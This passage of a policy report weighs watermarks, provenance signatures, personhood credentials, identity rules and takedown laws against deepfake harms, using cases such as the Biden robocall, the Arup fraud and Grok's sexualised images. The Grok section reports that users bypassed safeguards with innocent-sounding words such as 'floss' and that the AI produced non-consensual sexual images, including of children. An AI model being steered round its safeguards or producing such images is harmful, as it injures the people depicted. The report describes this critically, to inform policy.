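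Mosseri's memo supports both of the main approaches to synthetic media. He predicts that platforms will identify AI content well at first but get worse at it as the models improve. He thinks it will be more practical "to fingerprint real media than fake media", as Engadget's *Instagram chief* quotes him, and suggests that camera manufacturers sign images at capture. This would be signed metadata, not fingerprint matching against a database. Readers could then use credibility signals to judge the account and the camera's signature to judge the picture.

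Mosseri has an interest in who does the work. Engadget complains that he is leaving the problem to camera makers while offering few details about how signing would work at the necessary scale. *Who decides what's real in the age of AI?*, on om.co, raises the opposite concern, that Instagram will gain too much power by deciding whom people should trust. Mosseri called that an overstatement and replied that most social networks would show more credibility signals and that proof of what a camera captured would have to be industry-wide.

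Platforms also have to make sure people understand the signals. Facebook brought back free account verification in July 2026, but its blue badge no longer means what it once did, as Tabios (2026) explains in *Meta brings back free Facebook verification*. A reader who remembers the old badge may trust the new one for the wrong reason.

### Current proposals in Victoria, the Philippines and Thailand

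Mosseri wrote his memo because of synthetic media. Most of the governments now proposing identity checks or unmasking have been responding to something else.

Victoria's plan grew out of the state government's response to antisemitism. On 19 July 2026, the Labor government promised to let the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal make "demasking orders", according to *Big Tech Must Prevent Hate And Keep Kids Safe* (Premier of Victoria, 2026). These would force social media companies to reveal anonymous users accused of online vilification. *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts* (Stan, 2026) notes that Victoria would be the first Australian state to give a tribunal this power. The orders could presumably cover a deepfake that vilified someone, but they would not cover an investment scam that used a cloned voice.

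AAP reported that the government still had to consult the tribunal and draft the law, and that the opposition doubted the law would appear before the November election. Labor, which had proposed the plan, lost that election on 28 November, according to Xinhua's *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria* (2026). The plan's future now depends on the new government. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists it as "under deliberation" and shows no step after the July announcement.

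The Philippines proposed a much broader approach in January 2026. The draft rule would have tied every social media account to a legal identity through a registered SIM card, while letting users keep public pseudonyms. Authorities could have obtained the identity details by subpoena or court order, according to The Manila Times' *Groups oppose proposed DICT social media policy* (2026). The Department of Information and Communications Technology wanted to suppress scams, phishing, identity theft, cyber libel and the sexual exploitation of children, and to remove fake accounts that manipulate public opinion. Criminals can use synthetic media for all of these, but the department did not single it out in its stated aims.

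The department abandoned the compulsory scheme before the public comment period ended. *Philippines drops mandatory social media verification after rights, cost concerns* (Galvez, 2026) reports that the department chose voluntary public education instead, after people raised concerns about costs, platform practices and free speech.

By September the department was pursuing a different plan, to use the national ID in Meta's account verification. The department's secretary, Henry Aguda, told lawmakers on 7 September that Meta would send a team to study the idea, as Sampang (2026) reports in *Meta to study PH national ID integration with its platforms*. He said the focus was on making sure content suits the user's age. Meta worries that if it does this for one country, it will have to do it for about 170. It had agreed to study the idea but not to require the ID.

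Critics still fear that the plan would end anonymity. Aragoza warns that it could link people's government identities to everything they do online, and that a leak would then expose their activity as well as their names. The risk depends on the design. If Meta received only confirmation that a user was old enough, it would learn much less than if it had to store the user's ID number.

Some lawmakers want a stricter age check. Senator Panfilo Lacson proposed making the national ID the main way to verify age when someone opens a social media account, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Lacson wants National ID required for social media access* (2026). In October, the Senate passed a child-safety bill that bars everyone under 18 from social media, while the House passed one that sets a minimum age of 13 and requires parental consent up to 17. Congress had not reconciled the bills as of 2 November,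 according to Interaksyon's *Lawmakers urged to balance child online safety with digital rights* (2026).

According to *DICT wants social media rules locked in by Q3* (Romero, 2026), the department's wider plans for platforms do target deepfakes, along with disinformation and online scams. The rules would also require local content moderators and faster reporting channels.

Thailand's draft rule, a response to online crime, would require platforms to verify all users as well as advertisers, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Seeks Feedback on Requiring Social Media Platforms to Verify Users* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported in February that the responsible agency expected to publish the final rule by the second quarter, though it might consult the public again first. The rule would take effect 180 days after publication. Officials had set aside some other duties,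 which may return later, to put identity verification first.

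## The case for combining source and content records

Thailand's draft would make platforms collect every user's identity, while the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the company that makes the file. Some people think this is partly a false choice, because a digital signature can show who vouches for a file. The signature can identify the signer as a newspaper, by a nickname, or only as a unique person. Readers and platforms could then get much of what they want from identity checks without anyone publishing a legal name.

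### Trusting a source without a legal name

The blogger falkai, in *Why watermarking deepfakes is useless, and what we should do instead*, compares compulsory AI labels to a law that makes counterfeiters print "fake" on their banknotes. Real currency instead puts a hard-to-copy feature on the genuine notes. falkai wants publishers to sign what they release, so that people can spot a forgery by its missing signature.

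falkai also argues that the tool is a poor guide to trust. Authentic war photographs can be highly biased, and a deepfake can be legitimate, like those of the politician Imran Khan that campaigners used while he was in prison. A reader learns more from knowing that The Economist posted a video than from knowing that no AI was involved.

A source can earn this trust under a pseudonym. An anonymous blogger who has covered city hall for ten years could sign every post with the same private key, and an impostor who copied her name and picture could not produce the signature. Readers have little reason to trust a new key, because a con artist can create one whenever readers stop trusting the old one.

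That is hard on honest newcomers. Someone who films a police shooting and posts it from a new account has no record, even though the footage may be the most important of the day. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) expresses the hope that a missing C2PA record will eventually be a sign that content might not be trustworthy. This would encourage publishers to sign their content, but it would also count against the bystander.

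### A creator's signature inside the file

Since version 2.0, the core C2PA standard has focused on identifying machines, meaning the camera or program that signs the record. For people and organisations, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* points to specifications from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The group's "identity assertion" puts a second signature inside the record. For a photojournalist called Alice, it works as follows:

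1. Alice's software lists the statements she wants to stand behind, such as a description of her edits, with a hash of each. The list must include the statement that ties the record to this particular picture.
2. Alice, or a service acting for her, signs the list.
3. The software adds the signed list to the C2PA record and signs the whole record with its own key.

If someone moved Alice's signature to another picture, the hashes would no longer match. She doesn't have to vouch for everything in the record. If her photo editor, Bob, makes further changes, he can sign for those himself. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) treats a signature as evidence that the signer authorised the file or helped make it, but not as evidence of ownership.

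A news organisation can buy its own certificate for this purpose, which costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year. The IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers, but it doesn't judge whether their reporting is true.

Individuals can use an intermediary called an identity claims aggregator. Alice first proves to the aggregator that she controls certain accounts or holds certain credentials, and it stores the results. Whenever she publishes a picture, her software sends the aggregator the list of hashes and a token that identifies her. The aggregator returns a signed credential that is valid only for that picture.

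The identity readers see depends on what Alice proved. Under the group's October 2024 draft, if her passport was checked, the file contains her name exactly as it appears there. A check of her social media account requires only a username, and the draft's example is an account called "Silly Cats 929". The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* also lists control of a website and membership of an organisation as things she can prove. Alice can therefore sign under a pseudonym, but perhaps without anyone having seen her passport. A victim's lawyer would want her identity document checked even if the public sees only a nickname. The draft has no standard category for that combination, although it lets others add categories.

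The aggregator learns more than anyone else. It knows which identities Alice has connected and receives a request for each picture, so it could compile a list of everything she signs. Readers also have to trust it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can issue themselves a credential claiming any identity, with a valid signature. The Initiative's software therefore trusts only aggregators on an approved list.

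If Alice's name would put her in danger, a human rights organisation could redact it before publishing her footage. The IPTC notes that many tools don't support redaction properly yet. It recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher strips out the old record and signs a new one containing only what it will vouch for. Paul Reinitz, a consultant the IPTC quotes, thinks content cannot be both completely anonymous and verifiably authentic. In this arrangement, Alice identifies herself to a newsroom, and the public sees only the newsroom's name.

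The standard is further along than the products that support it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts the working group, has ratified version 1.1 and lists 1.2 as a draft. France Télévisions already signs its daily news broadcast with a C2PA certificate. But in July 2026 the IPTC knew of only one commercial product, from Trufo, with built-in support for the identity method it recommends to publishers.

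### Anonymous credentials, from issue to proof

An anonymous credential cryptographically proves one fact about its holder without revealing who the holder is. Researchers first proposed such credentials in the 1980s. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) suggests using them against fake accounts, which AI makes cheaper to run and harder to recognise. Each credential proves that its holder is a real person and that the issuer has given that person only one.

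Imagine that a woman called Mina wants to join a forum as "sunflower88". The process could work like this:

1. Mina shows an issuer, such as a tax office, evidence that she is a real person. The office checks that she has not already received a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, *s*. The office signs it in a form that hides the number from the office itself, and records that Mina has had her credential.
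3. When she joins the forum, her phone combines the secret with the forum's name, *d*, to compute *n* = H(*s*, *d*), where H is a cryptographic hash.
4. The phone sends *n* with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that *n* comes from a secret the tax office has signed.
5. The forum checks the proof and looks up whether *n* already has an account.

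This is one possible construction, and Adler and colleagues don't insist on a particular one. Here, Mina always has the same *n* on the forum, so the forum will notice if she tries to register twice. She would have a different *n* on a dating site, and the two sites could not use these numbers to discover that they share a user. The tax office could not help them, because it never saw *s*.

Credentials also need to expire or require regular checks, because otherwise people could steal or sell them too easily. If Mina's phone creates a new secret at each renewal, she gets a new *n*, and a forum that banned her will not recognise her. If the office instead helps her recover the old secret, it may have to store more information about her.

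Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, since without a limit one person could pose as thousands.

Suppose the forum accepts credentials from five issuers and allows three accounts for each credential. One person can then open at most 15 accounts, so someone who wants 10,000 needs all the credentials of 667 people. At 50 dollars a person, these would cost 33,350 dollars. A government trying to influence a foreign election could easily pay this, but most teenagers could not. Adler and colleagues expect this kind of trade in credentials, which they call "authentication farms", to develop around any service that doesn't limit how often people can use a credential.

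These limits can help when there is no synthetic content to mark. For example, an operator might run thousands of fake accounts that only repost things real people wrote. None of this content is synthetic, but readers still get a false impression of how many people agree with it.

In 2024 Adler and colleagues pointed to several related projects, including British Columbia's Person Credential and the EU's planned digital identity wallets. The EU's revised identity law lets people use a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify themselves. Privacy campaigners have objected that the wallet's technical framework does too little to stop companies from asking for more data than the law allows. Some governments restricted Worldcoin, a private proof-of-personhood system, over its data collection, and later lifted some of the restrictions.

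### Why a unique person can still be unknown

If Mina posts a fake nude of a colleague, the forum can ban *n* and stop her from returning with the same credential. The colleague can get a court order against the forum, but the forum can hand over only a number that the tax office cannot match to a person. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they discuss lawsuits over AI agents. A victim can sue the person behind an agent only if someone can identify that person, and a personhood credential alone does not allow that.

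The forum might have other clues, such as Mina's internet address. The credential does not hide these, so they might lead the police to her anyway.

In the earlier example of a 1,000-dollar investment fraud, identity checks led to an expected penalty of 1,040 dollars, with 720 from bans and 320 from the courts. A personhood credential could preserve most of the 720, since a banned fraudster would have few ways to return. But it would remove the 320 unless other evidence identified him, making the fraud profitable again.

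Personhood credentials therefore work best against abuse that needs many accounts. A political fake reaches fewer people if its maker cannot create many accounts to share it, but a fake nude or a scam can do harm from a single account. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who lets an AI agent run a romance scam from one verified dating profile. They expect this to succeed less often than a scam run from many profiles at once, but it could still find a victim.

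### A credential that a court can open

A different kind of credential keeps Mina anonymous unless certain conditions are met. When she joins the forum, her phone encrypts her legal name so that only an outside body can decrypt it. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name matches the one on her credential. Without this proof, she could encrypt a false name and nobody would notice until a court needed her real one.

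The forum stores the encrypted name but cannot read it. If a court orders disclosure, the forum sends the encrypted name to the outside body, which decrypts it and tells the court who Mina is. Readers see "sunflower88" throughout. The pseudonym is still traceable, but a hacker who copied the forum's database would not get a list of names, and the courts could again add the 320 dollars of expected penalty that a personhood credential removed.

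Laws or contracts have to set the conditions for disclosure, because cryptography provides no way to tell whether a court order is fair. The same key would decrypt the name of a blackmailer or a woman who had joked about the president.

### A watermark that carries a customer code

A company that runs a generator could use its watermark's payload to store a customer code. If the watermark survived, the company could trace a clip to the customer who generated it, even after the clip had passed through ten anonymous accounts. Readers would learn only which company's model made the clip.

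The code would point to the maker even when someone else caused the harm, for example if a teacher made a fake for a lesson and a pupil posted it as real.

The decoder could also identify the wrong customer. A code for a billion customers needs at least 30 bits, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. If the decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get the full code right only 74% of the time. About 93% of the possible codes would belong to customers, so most misread codes would match another customer.

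The company could reduce this risk by assigning each customer a random 64-bit code. A misread code would then almost never match any customer. But the decoder would read all 64 bits correctly only 53% of the time, and extra bits for correcting errors would make the watermark easier to see or damage. A company that wants to use such codes as evidence should publish how often they identify the wrong person.

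| Design | What readers learn | What the platform learns | Who can supply a legal name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's signature | The name or account the creator chose to show | The same | An aggregator or publisher, if it knows the name |
| Personhood credential | At most, that a unique person holds the account | A number that is valid only on that platform | Nobody, from the credential alone |
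| Credential a court can open | A nickname | An encrypted name it cannot read | Whoever holds the decryption key |
| Watermark with a customer code | Which company's model made the file | The same | The company, if it knows its customer |

### India's and China's rules

One set of rules in India covers both labels and the disclosure of users' identities. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued the rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. MeitY's gazette notice, *Corrigenda* (2026), corrected references to criminal statutes on 26 February.

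The rules cover synthetic audio and visual content and exempt routine work such as colour correction. Covered content must carry a label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Before an upload goes live, large platforms must ask the user to declare whether it is synthetic, verify the answer and add a label if needed (SCC Online, 2026). A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

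Services that let people create or spread synthetic content must also warn them that unlawful use may lead to the disclosure of their identity, according to Freshfields. The human rights organisation WITNESS objects in *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that a platform may give a user's identity to someone who claims to be the victim or to act for the victim. The disclosure must follow applicable law, but the rules don't require the platform to notify the user first and offer no way to contest the identification.

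This is riskier for the user than Victoria's plan, which would have a tribunal decide. It may still disappoint the victim if the platform never checked who the user was.

The unique identifier shows which platform's computer system handled the content. It doesn't contain the user's name or record how the content was made. However, WITNESS warns that nothing in the rules stops the government from making platforms match identifiers to accounts. The identifier could then work much like a customer code in a watermark. The rules also forbid removing metadata, so a journalist could not lawfully redact an identifier that exposed her source.

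The government presents the rules as protection against deception. In August 2026 the minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that labels and traceable metadata help users recognise synthetic material, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Later that month, an official said the ministry might issue a separate rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories and directions or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Such a rule could make it easier for the ministry to change how platforms use the identifiers.

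China combines labels and identification through separate rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures on 14 March 2025. Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated images, audio and video have needed both a visible label and one in the metadata, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*. The country's general real-name rule covers identification. Viewers can learn from the label that a clip is synthetic, and the police can use the platform's records to find out who posted it, so nobody's name needs to be in the file.

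### Whoever can reveal a name is a target

The main objection to these combinations is that anyone who can reveal a name can be forced or bribed to do so, or can have the data stolen. This applies to the aggregator that knows who Alice is, the body that can decrypt Mina's name and the company that keeps a list of customer codes.

One answer is to divide the decryption key among several holders. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share of the key to a thief in a given year. With a single holder, the risk to everyone's anonymity is also 5%. If there are three holders and a thief needs any two shares, it falls to

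3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Requiring two shares makes a bribe less useful, because the briber has to corrupt two holders instead of one. Requiring all three would cut the risk to about one in 8,000, but a single lost share would then block every lawful request.

However, the calculation assumes that the holders fail independently. If all three are in one country, its parliament can pass a law that compels them all at once, so dividing the key protects people much better from thieves than from their own government. Placing the holders in different countries makes it harder to compel them all, but it also gives foreign governments a say in whether a victim gets a name.

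A personhood credential avoids this problem by never creating the link between the name and the account. Adler and colleagues warn that governments may force platforms to hand over their records, and argue that a fully private credential has to withstand this. But a dishonest issuer could still create credentials for people who don't exist, and a dishonest platform could trick users into uploading their passports by claiming it needs to renew their credentials. Outside audits would help guard against dishonest issuers, but users would have to learn never to give a platform their passport.

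Adler and colleagues suggest that policymakers decide which services should accept a personhood credential instead of an identity check. Ordinary posting seems a good candidate, because most people who post have done nothing a court needs to investigate. Advertisers have a weaker claim to anonymity, since they pay to reach strangers and often ask them for money.

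## Is the harm in the deception or in the content itself?

Supporters of marking and of identity binding first disagree about what makes synthetic media harmful. If people are hurt because somebody believes something false, telling viewers how a file was made may be enough. If the content itself hurts people, telling viewers helps much less, and the victim needs someone to stop the poster or take the file down.

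A deception harm happens because someone holds a false belief, while a content harm happens even when nobody is fooled. We can tell them apart by asking how much damage would remain if every viewer knew exactly how the file was made. The fake clip of the mayor confessing to bribery would then do very little damage, but a fake nude of a schoolgirl would still do most of its damage, because her classmates would still have the picture and she would still have to sit in a room with them.

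Some files do harm both by deceiving viewers and through their content. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) lists psychological harm, damage to reputation, lost jobs and sexual blackmail among the risks of sexualised deepfakes. If an employer turns a woman down because he thinks such a picture is real, a mark could correct his mistake, but it would do much less for her distress. The commissioner also found that a picture of an identifiable person is that person's information whether or not it shows anything real, so marking it as synthetic would not remove the need for her consent.

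### Four hard examples

Suppose someone posts a fake nude of a colleague, captions it "AI-generated" and leaves its C2PA record intact. He has been honest about how he made the picture, but that hardly helps his colleague. Platforms can use marks to block uploads as well as label them, but a mark does not show consent, so a platform would have to block all synthetic nudity or check consent in some other way. Identity binding at least gives the colleague someone to sue, though by then people have seen the picture.

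Marking fails differently when a genuine photograph has a false caption. Someone might post a real picture of a 2019 flood and claim it was taken last night. A signed record from the camera might include the date and expose the lie, but the poster can remove the record. If readers learn only that a camera took the picture, they may find the caption more believable. Wu and colleagues point out that misleading captions undermined photographs as evidence long before image generators existed. Identity binding makes the person who wrote the caption answerable for it, although he may not have broken any law.

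Labelled satire deceives nobody as long as the label stays on. Suppose a comedian posts a labelled synthetic video of a prime minister singing about his tax returns, and a stranger crops out the label and reposts the video as real. A watermark can help because it may survive in the stranger's copy. Identity binding could help find the stranger, who is responsible for the deception, but if everyone has to register, an angry prime minister could also find the comedian more easily.

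In the last example, a candidate who has lost her voice to ALS approves a speech, and a model reads it in a clone of her old voice. A detector would correctly identify the audio as synthetic, which might lead a voter to think the speech is a forgery. A forgery made with the same tool would carry the same watermark. Voters need to know whether the candidate approved the message, which her campaign could show by signing the file or posting it from a verified account.

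New Hampshire already has a rule of this kind for recorded political calls. According to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), these calls must identify the candidate or organisation behind the message and whoever is paying for it. Callers also may not knowingly misrepresent where a call comes from. Both rules apply whether a person or a model reads the script.

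### The Biden robocall of January 2024

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, broke both rules two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. On the evening of 21 January 2024, he had 9,581 calls sent to voters in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed the scheme from emails, payments and an interview with Kramer. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script and included "malarkey" because Biden is known for the word. A street magician he knew generated the voice for $150, using software from ElevenLabs. Kramer made the calls appear to come from a former state party chair who was helping to run a pro-Biden campaign.

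Investigators traced the calls through business records, although Kramer had told the magician that the false number made this impossible. An industry group that traces illegal calls found that Lingo Telecom had put some of these calls on the network, and Lingo named its customer, Life Corp. On 7 February, 17 days after they were made, Life answered a subpoena and disclosed that a related company had placed the calls for Kramer. The magician told his story to the press later that month, and Kramer then admitted responsibility.

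A watermark would probably have done little for the voters who answered the phone, since they had no detector. Phone companies could in principle scan calls for watermarks, but they would also flag the candidate with ALS. The public learned that the recording was fake without a watermark, because the White House confirmed it the next day. A watermark with a customer code would have led investigators to the magician first, and they would still have needed him to name Kramer.

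The three voters who later sued Kramer had all realised that the caller was not Biden, and all of them voted. The court still treated them as victims of an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters, so the law can punish a failed attempt at deception. These three would have learned nothing new from a mark, but it might have helped others among the thousands who received the call.

American phone companies already had a system for vouching for callers, called STIR/SHAKEN, which works much like signed metadata. The company that puts a call on the network signs a statement about the caller, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. There are three ratings:

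- **A:** the company knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** it knows the customer but has not verified the number.
- **C:** it has no relationship with the caller, as often happens with calls from abroad.

In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the FCC accused Lingo of giving an A rating to 2,000 of the fake Biden calls. Each call carried a valid signature on a false statement. The rating made other phone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious, so Lingo's careless identity check made the deception easier. Lingo had relied on a one-page form from Life, and one commissioner remarked that the FCC had never required anything stricter.

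Identifying Kramer was easier than punishing him. The FCC fined him $6 million, which was $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, doubled because the conduct was so serious. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all criminal charges, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The voters' civil case required less proof, and Kramer never responded to it. The court ordered him to pay the three voters $7,500 each and permanently barred him from similar schemes, according to Free Speech For People, which represented the voters. In December, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he was refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC.

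Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), to check each customer's identity and line of business against independent records. A phone company that wants to stay in business has to deal with its regulator, so identity rules may work better on the companies that carry a message than on the person who sends it.

### The video call that cost Arup HK$200 million

The fraud against Arup began in the same month, when an employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with people he took to be the officer and other colleagues. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post.

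The criminals had made the video in advance from clips of the officer they found online. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, the employee never interacted with anyone on the call. The criminals ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

A watermark would have helped only if it had survived the video software and triggered a warning on the employee's screen. The criminals could also have chosen a tool that didn't add one, and the absence of a warning might then have reassured him. He needed evidence that the chief financial officer was really there. The Hong Kong police suggest asking the other person to turn their head, or phoning them to confirm the request. A recording could not have followed the instruction, and a call to the real officer could have quickly exposed the fraud. Wu and colleagues also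 recommend confirming important requests through an independent channel before acting on them.

This is a kind of identity check that registering everyone who posts on social media would not have provided. A scam advertisement is easier to control because a platform can check who is buying the ad.

The police could also look for names at the banks, because the money went to local accounts and banks check their customers' identities. But a bank account, like a SIM card, may be registered to the wrong person, and the police were still investigating in late June 2024, about five months after the fraud.

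Criminals can also use synthetic media to defeat the identity check. In August 2023 the Hong Kong police arrested nine people from a syndicate suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The loans involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost.

There was also no public post to take down. Requiring a second person to approve large payments might have stopped the fraud, and delaying payments to new accounts might have saved some of the money. Neither measure depends on knowing whether a video is synthetic.

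### Grok's sexualised images

A mark can do little when everyone already knows that a picture is fake, as with Grok's images on X. A user could reply to someone's photograph and tell the @Grok account to undress the person. @Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread, so readers could see that a chatbot had made the picture and which account had asked for it.

The misuse grew after 23 and 24 December 2025, when xAI introduced a button for editing images on X. Users got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "floss". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the exact number but concluded that sexualised images of children and non-consensual intimate images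 were on the companies' platforms.

A watermark might have helped a woman prove to an employer that a copy he found elsewhere was fake, but readers of the original thread would have learned nothing new from it.

xAI had expected accounts to discourage abuse. In its privacy assessment, it planned to limit how often people could use Grok without logging in, so that most abuse would come from "a verifiable Grok User account" that it could block. The commissioner found that xAI had not considered what would happen if large numbers of users made sexualised deepfakes and the safeguards were too weak to stop them. X suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police, but many users had evidently been willing to make their requests in public.

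This is only a partial test of identity binding. An account that a company can block differs from a checked legal name, and users might have behaved differently if they had expected the police to know their names. On 8 January xAI restricted image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers, which would usually give the company a payment record for each user. The same day, it blocked @Grok from answering prompts for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, so the effects of the two changes are difficult to separate.

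The non-profit AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. In its sample from 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. The timing suggests that restricting the generator helped, though public criticism may have changed what users asked for. A person shown in minimal clothing has also not necessarily been undressed without consent. X told the commissioner that violations had fallen by about half but did not make the starting number clear.

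The authorities have mostly pursued the companies rather than individual users. In June 2026 the Canadian commissioner recommended suspending the image generator until X and xAI proved their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with his findings and kept the generator running. They accepted his other recommendations, including annual outside audits, but he considered the matter unresolved.

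Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the European Commission's investigation of X had not produced an outcome by early December. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the week her article appeared. She questions whether new rules will help if regulators do not enforce the ones they have.

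In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). They allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its AI products and failed to stop the images from spreading. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued. In one of their cases, abusers had used pictures from a school yearbook and a homecoming celebration, which shows how little material someone needs to make such an image.

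### Removal without a mark or a name

A victim who mainly wants people to stop seeing a picture can ask the platform to remove it. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. The victim doesn't have to find out who posted it or show which model made it. The remedy works equally well for a genuine photograph shared without consent. In that case, a provenance record could make matters worse by proving that the picture is real.

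The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. It could use fingerprint matching, but Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. A company might also argue that a cropped copy is not identical, even though it looks the same to a victim.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). It also covers services that routinely publish non-consensual intimate images. It excludes email and broadband providers, as *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* explains. If a boy emails a fake nude to three friends, the person depicted therefore can't use the Act to make the email company remove it.

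The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. It opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no process for making them (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088, so ignoring 100 requests could cost about $5.3 million if each counted as one violation.

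The day after enforcement began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said the companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal, but it did not formally find that they had broken the law. Federal prosecutors in New York have also announced the arrest of two people for violating the Act, according to Orrick. Those arrests did require identifying the suspects. The government has so far been willing to act, but warning letters don't show how often platforms meet the deadline.

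Removal also comes after at least some of the harm. A victim has to discover the picture before she can report it, and anyone who has saved a copy can post it again. According to news reports that the Canadian commissioner cited, Grok was making over 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour in early January. At that rate, it would make at least 288,000 more in the 48 hours a platform has to answer a removal request.

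A 48-hour removal deadline would be too slow for many political fakes. The last Biden robocall went out at 7:12 on Sunday evening, so a deadline counted from then would have expired on Tuesday evening, after most people had voted. A faster deadline for political content would give platforms less time to tell a forgery from satire, and politicians would have a reason to report both. Intimate images suit a removal rule better because a platform rarely has to decide whether the picture is real.

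The table compares what the three remedies can do, assuming that each works as intended.

| Harm | Marking | Identity binding | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake that viewers know is fake | Almost nothing, unless the platform uses the mark to block it | Can give the victim someone to sue and the platform someone to ban | Limits further viewing, but not saved copies |
| Sexual deepfake presented as real | Can show that it is fake, but the humiliation remains | Same as above | Same as above |
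| Genuine intimate picture shared without consent | Does not help, and may confirm that it is real | Can identify the person who shared it | Works as well as for a deepfake |
| Fake political recording | Can correct the belief if the information reaches voters in time | Can identify the culprit, often after the vote | Often too slow, and cannot undo a phone call |
| Fraud on a private video call | Little, because criminals can choose an unmarked tool | Confirming the caller's identity can prevent it, and bank records may help afterwards | Nothing public to remove |
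| Scam advertisement | Can warn viewers that a celebrity's endorsement is synthetic | Can check the buyer before the advertisement runs | Protects people who have not yet seen it |
| Genuine photograph with a false caption | May reveal the true date if the record survives | Makes the person who wrote the caption answerable | Requires someone to judge whether the caption is false |
| Satire that someone reposts as real | Can show that it is synthetic if the watermark survives | Can find the person who reposted it, but may expose the satirist | May take down the lawful original too |

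## Does a checked identity deter abuse, and who gets round it?

An identity check might deter abuse by making posters traceable, and it might help a platform keep out people it has banned. Research on deterrence has mainly looked at insults in South Korean forums, while the best evidence on keeping people out comes from scam advertisements in Taiwan. There is much less evidence on deepfakes.

### Insults before and after South Korea's 2007 law

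South Korea's real-name law took effect in July 2007 and at first covered 37 websites, each with more than 300,000 visitors a day. Users proved who they were with a national registration number, and online libel could bring up to three years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $20,000).

In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim studied two of these sites. Users of a large portal's political board appeared under nicknames, while users of a leading newspaper's forum already appeared under their real names. They searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, such as a vulgar nickname for the president. Cho and Kim compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after it, and made the same comparison for the previous summer, before the law existed.

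| Share of posts containing | 2007, before the law | 2007, after the law | Same periods in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words, nickname site | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95%, then 6.68% |
| Slanderous expressions, nickname site | 31.19% | 22.73% (probably 27.73%) | 29.16%, then 33.47% |
| Swear words, real-name site | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88%, then 5.17% |
| Slanderous expressions, real-name site | 18.85% | 17.67% | 21.62%, then 17.84% |

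On the nickname site, the share of posts with swear words fell by 1.45 percentage points after the law. A year earlier it had risen by 0.73 points. If it would have risen by the same amount in 2007 without the law, the law lowered it by 1.45 + 0.73 = 2.18 points, or about two posts in every hundred.

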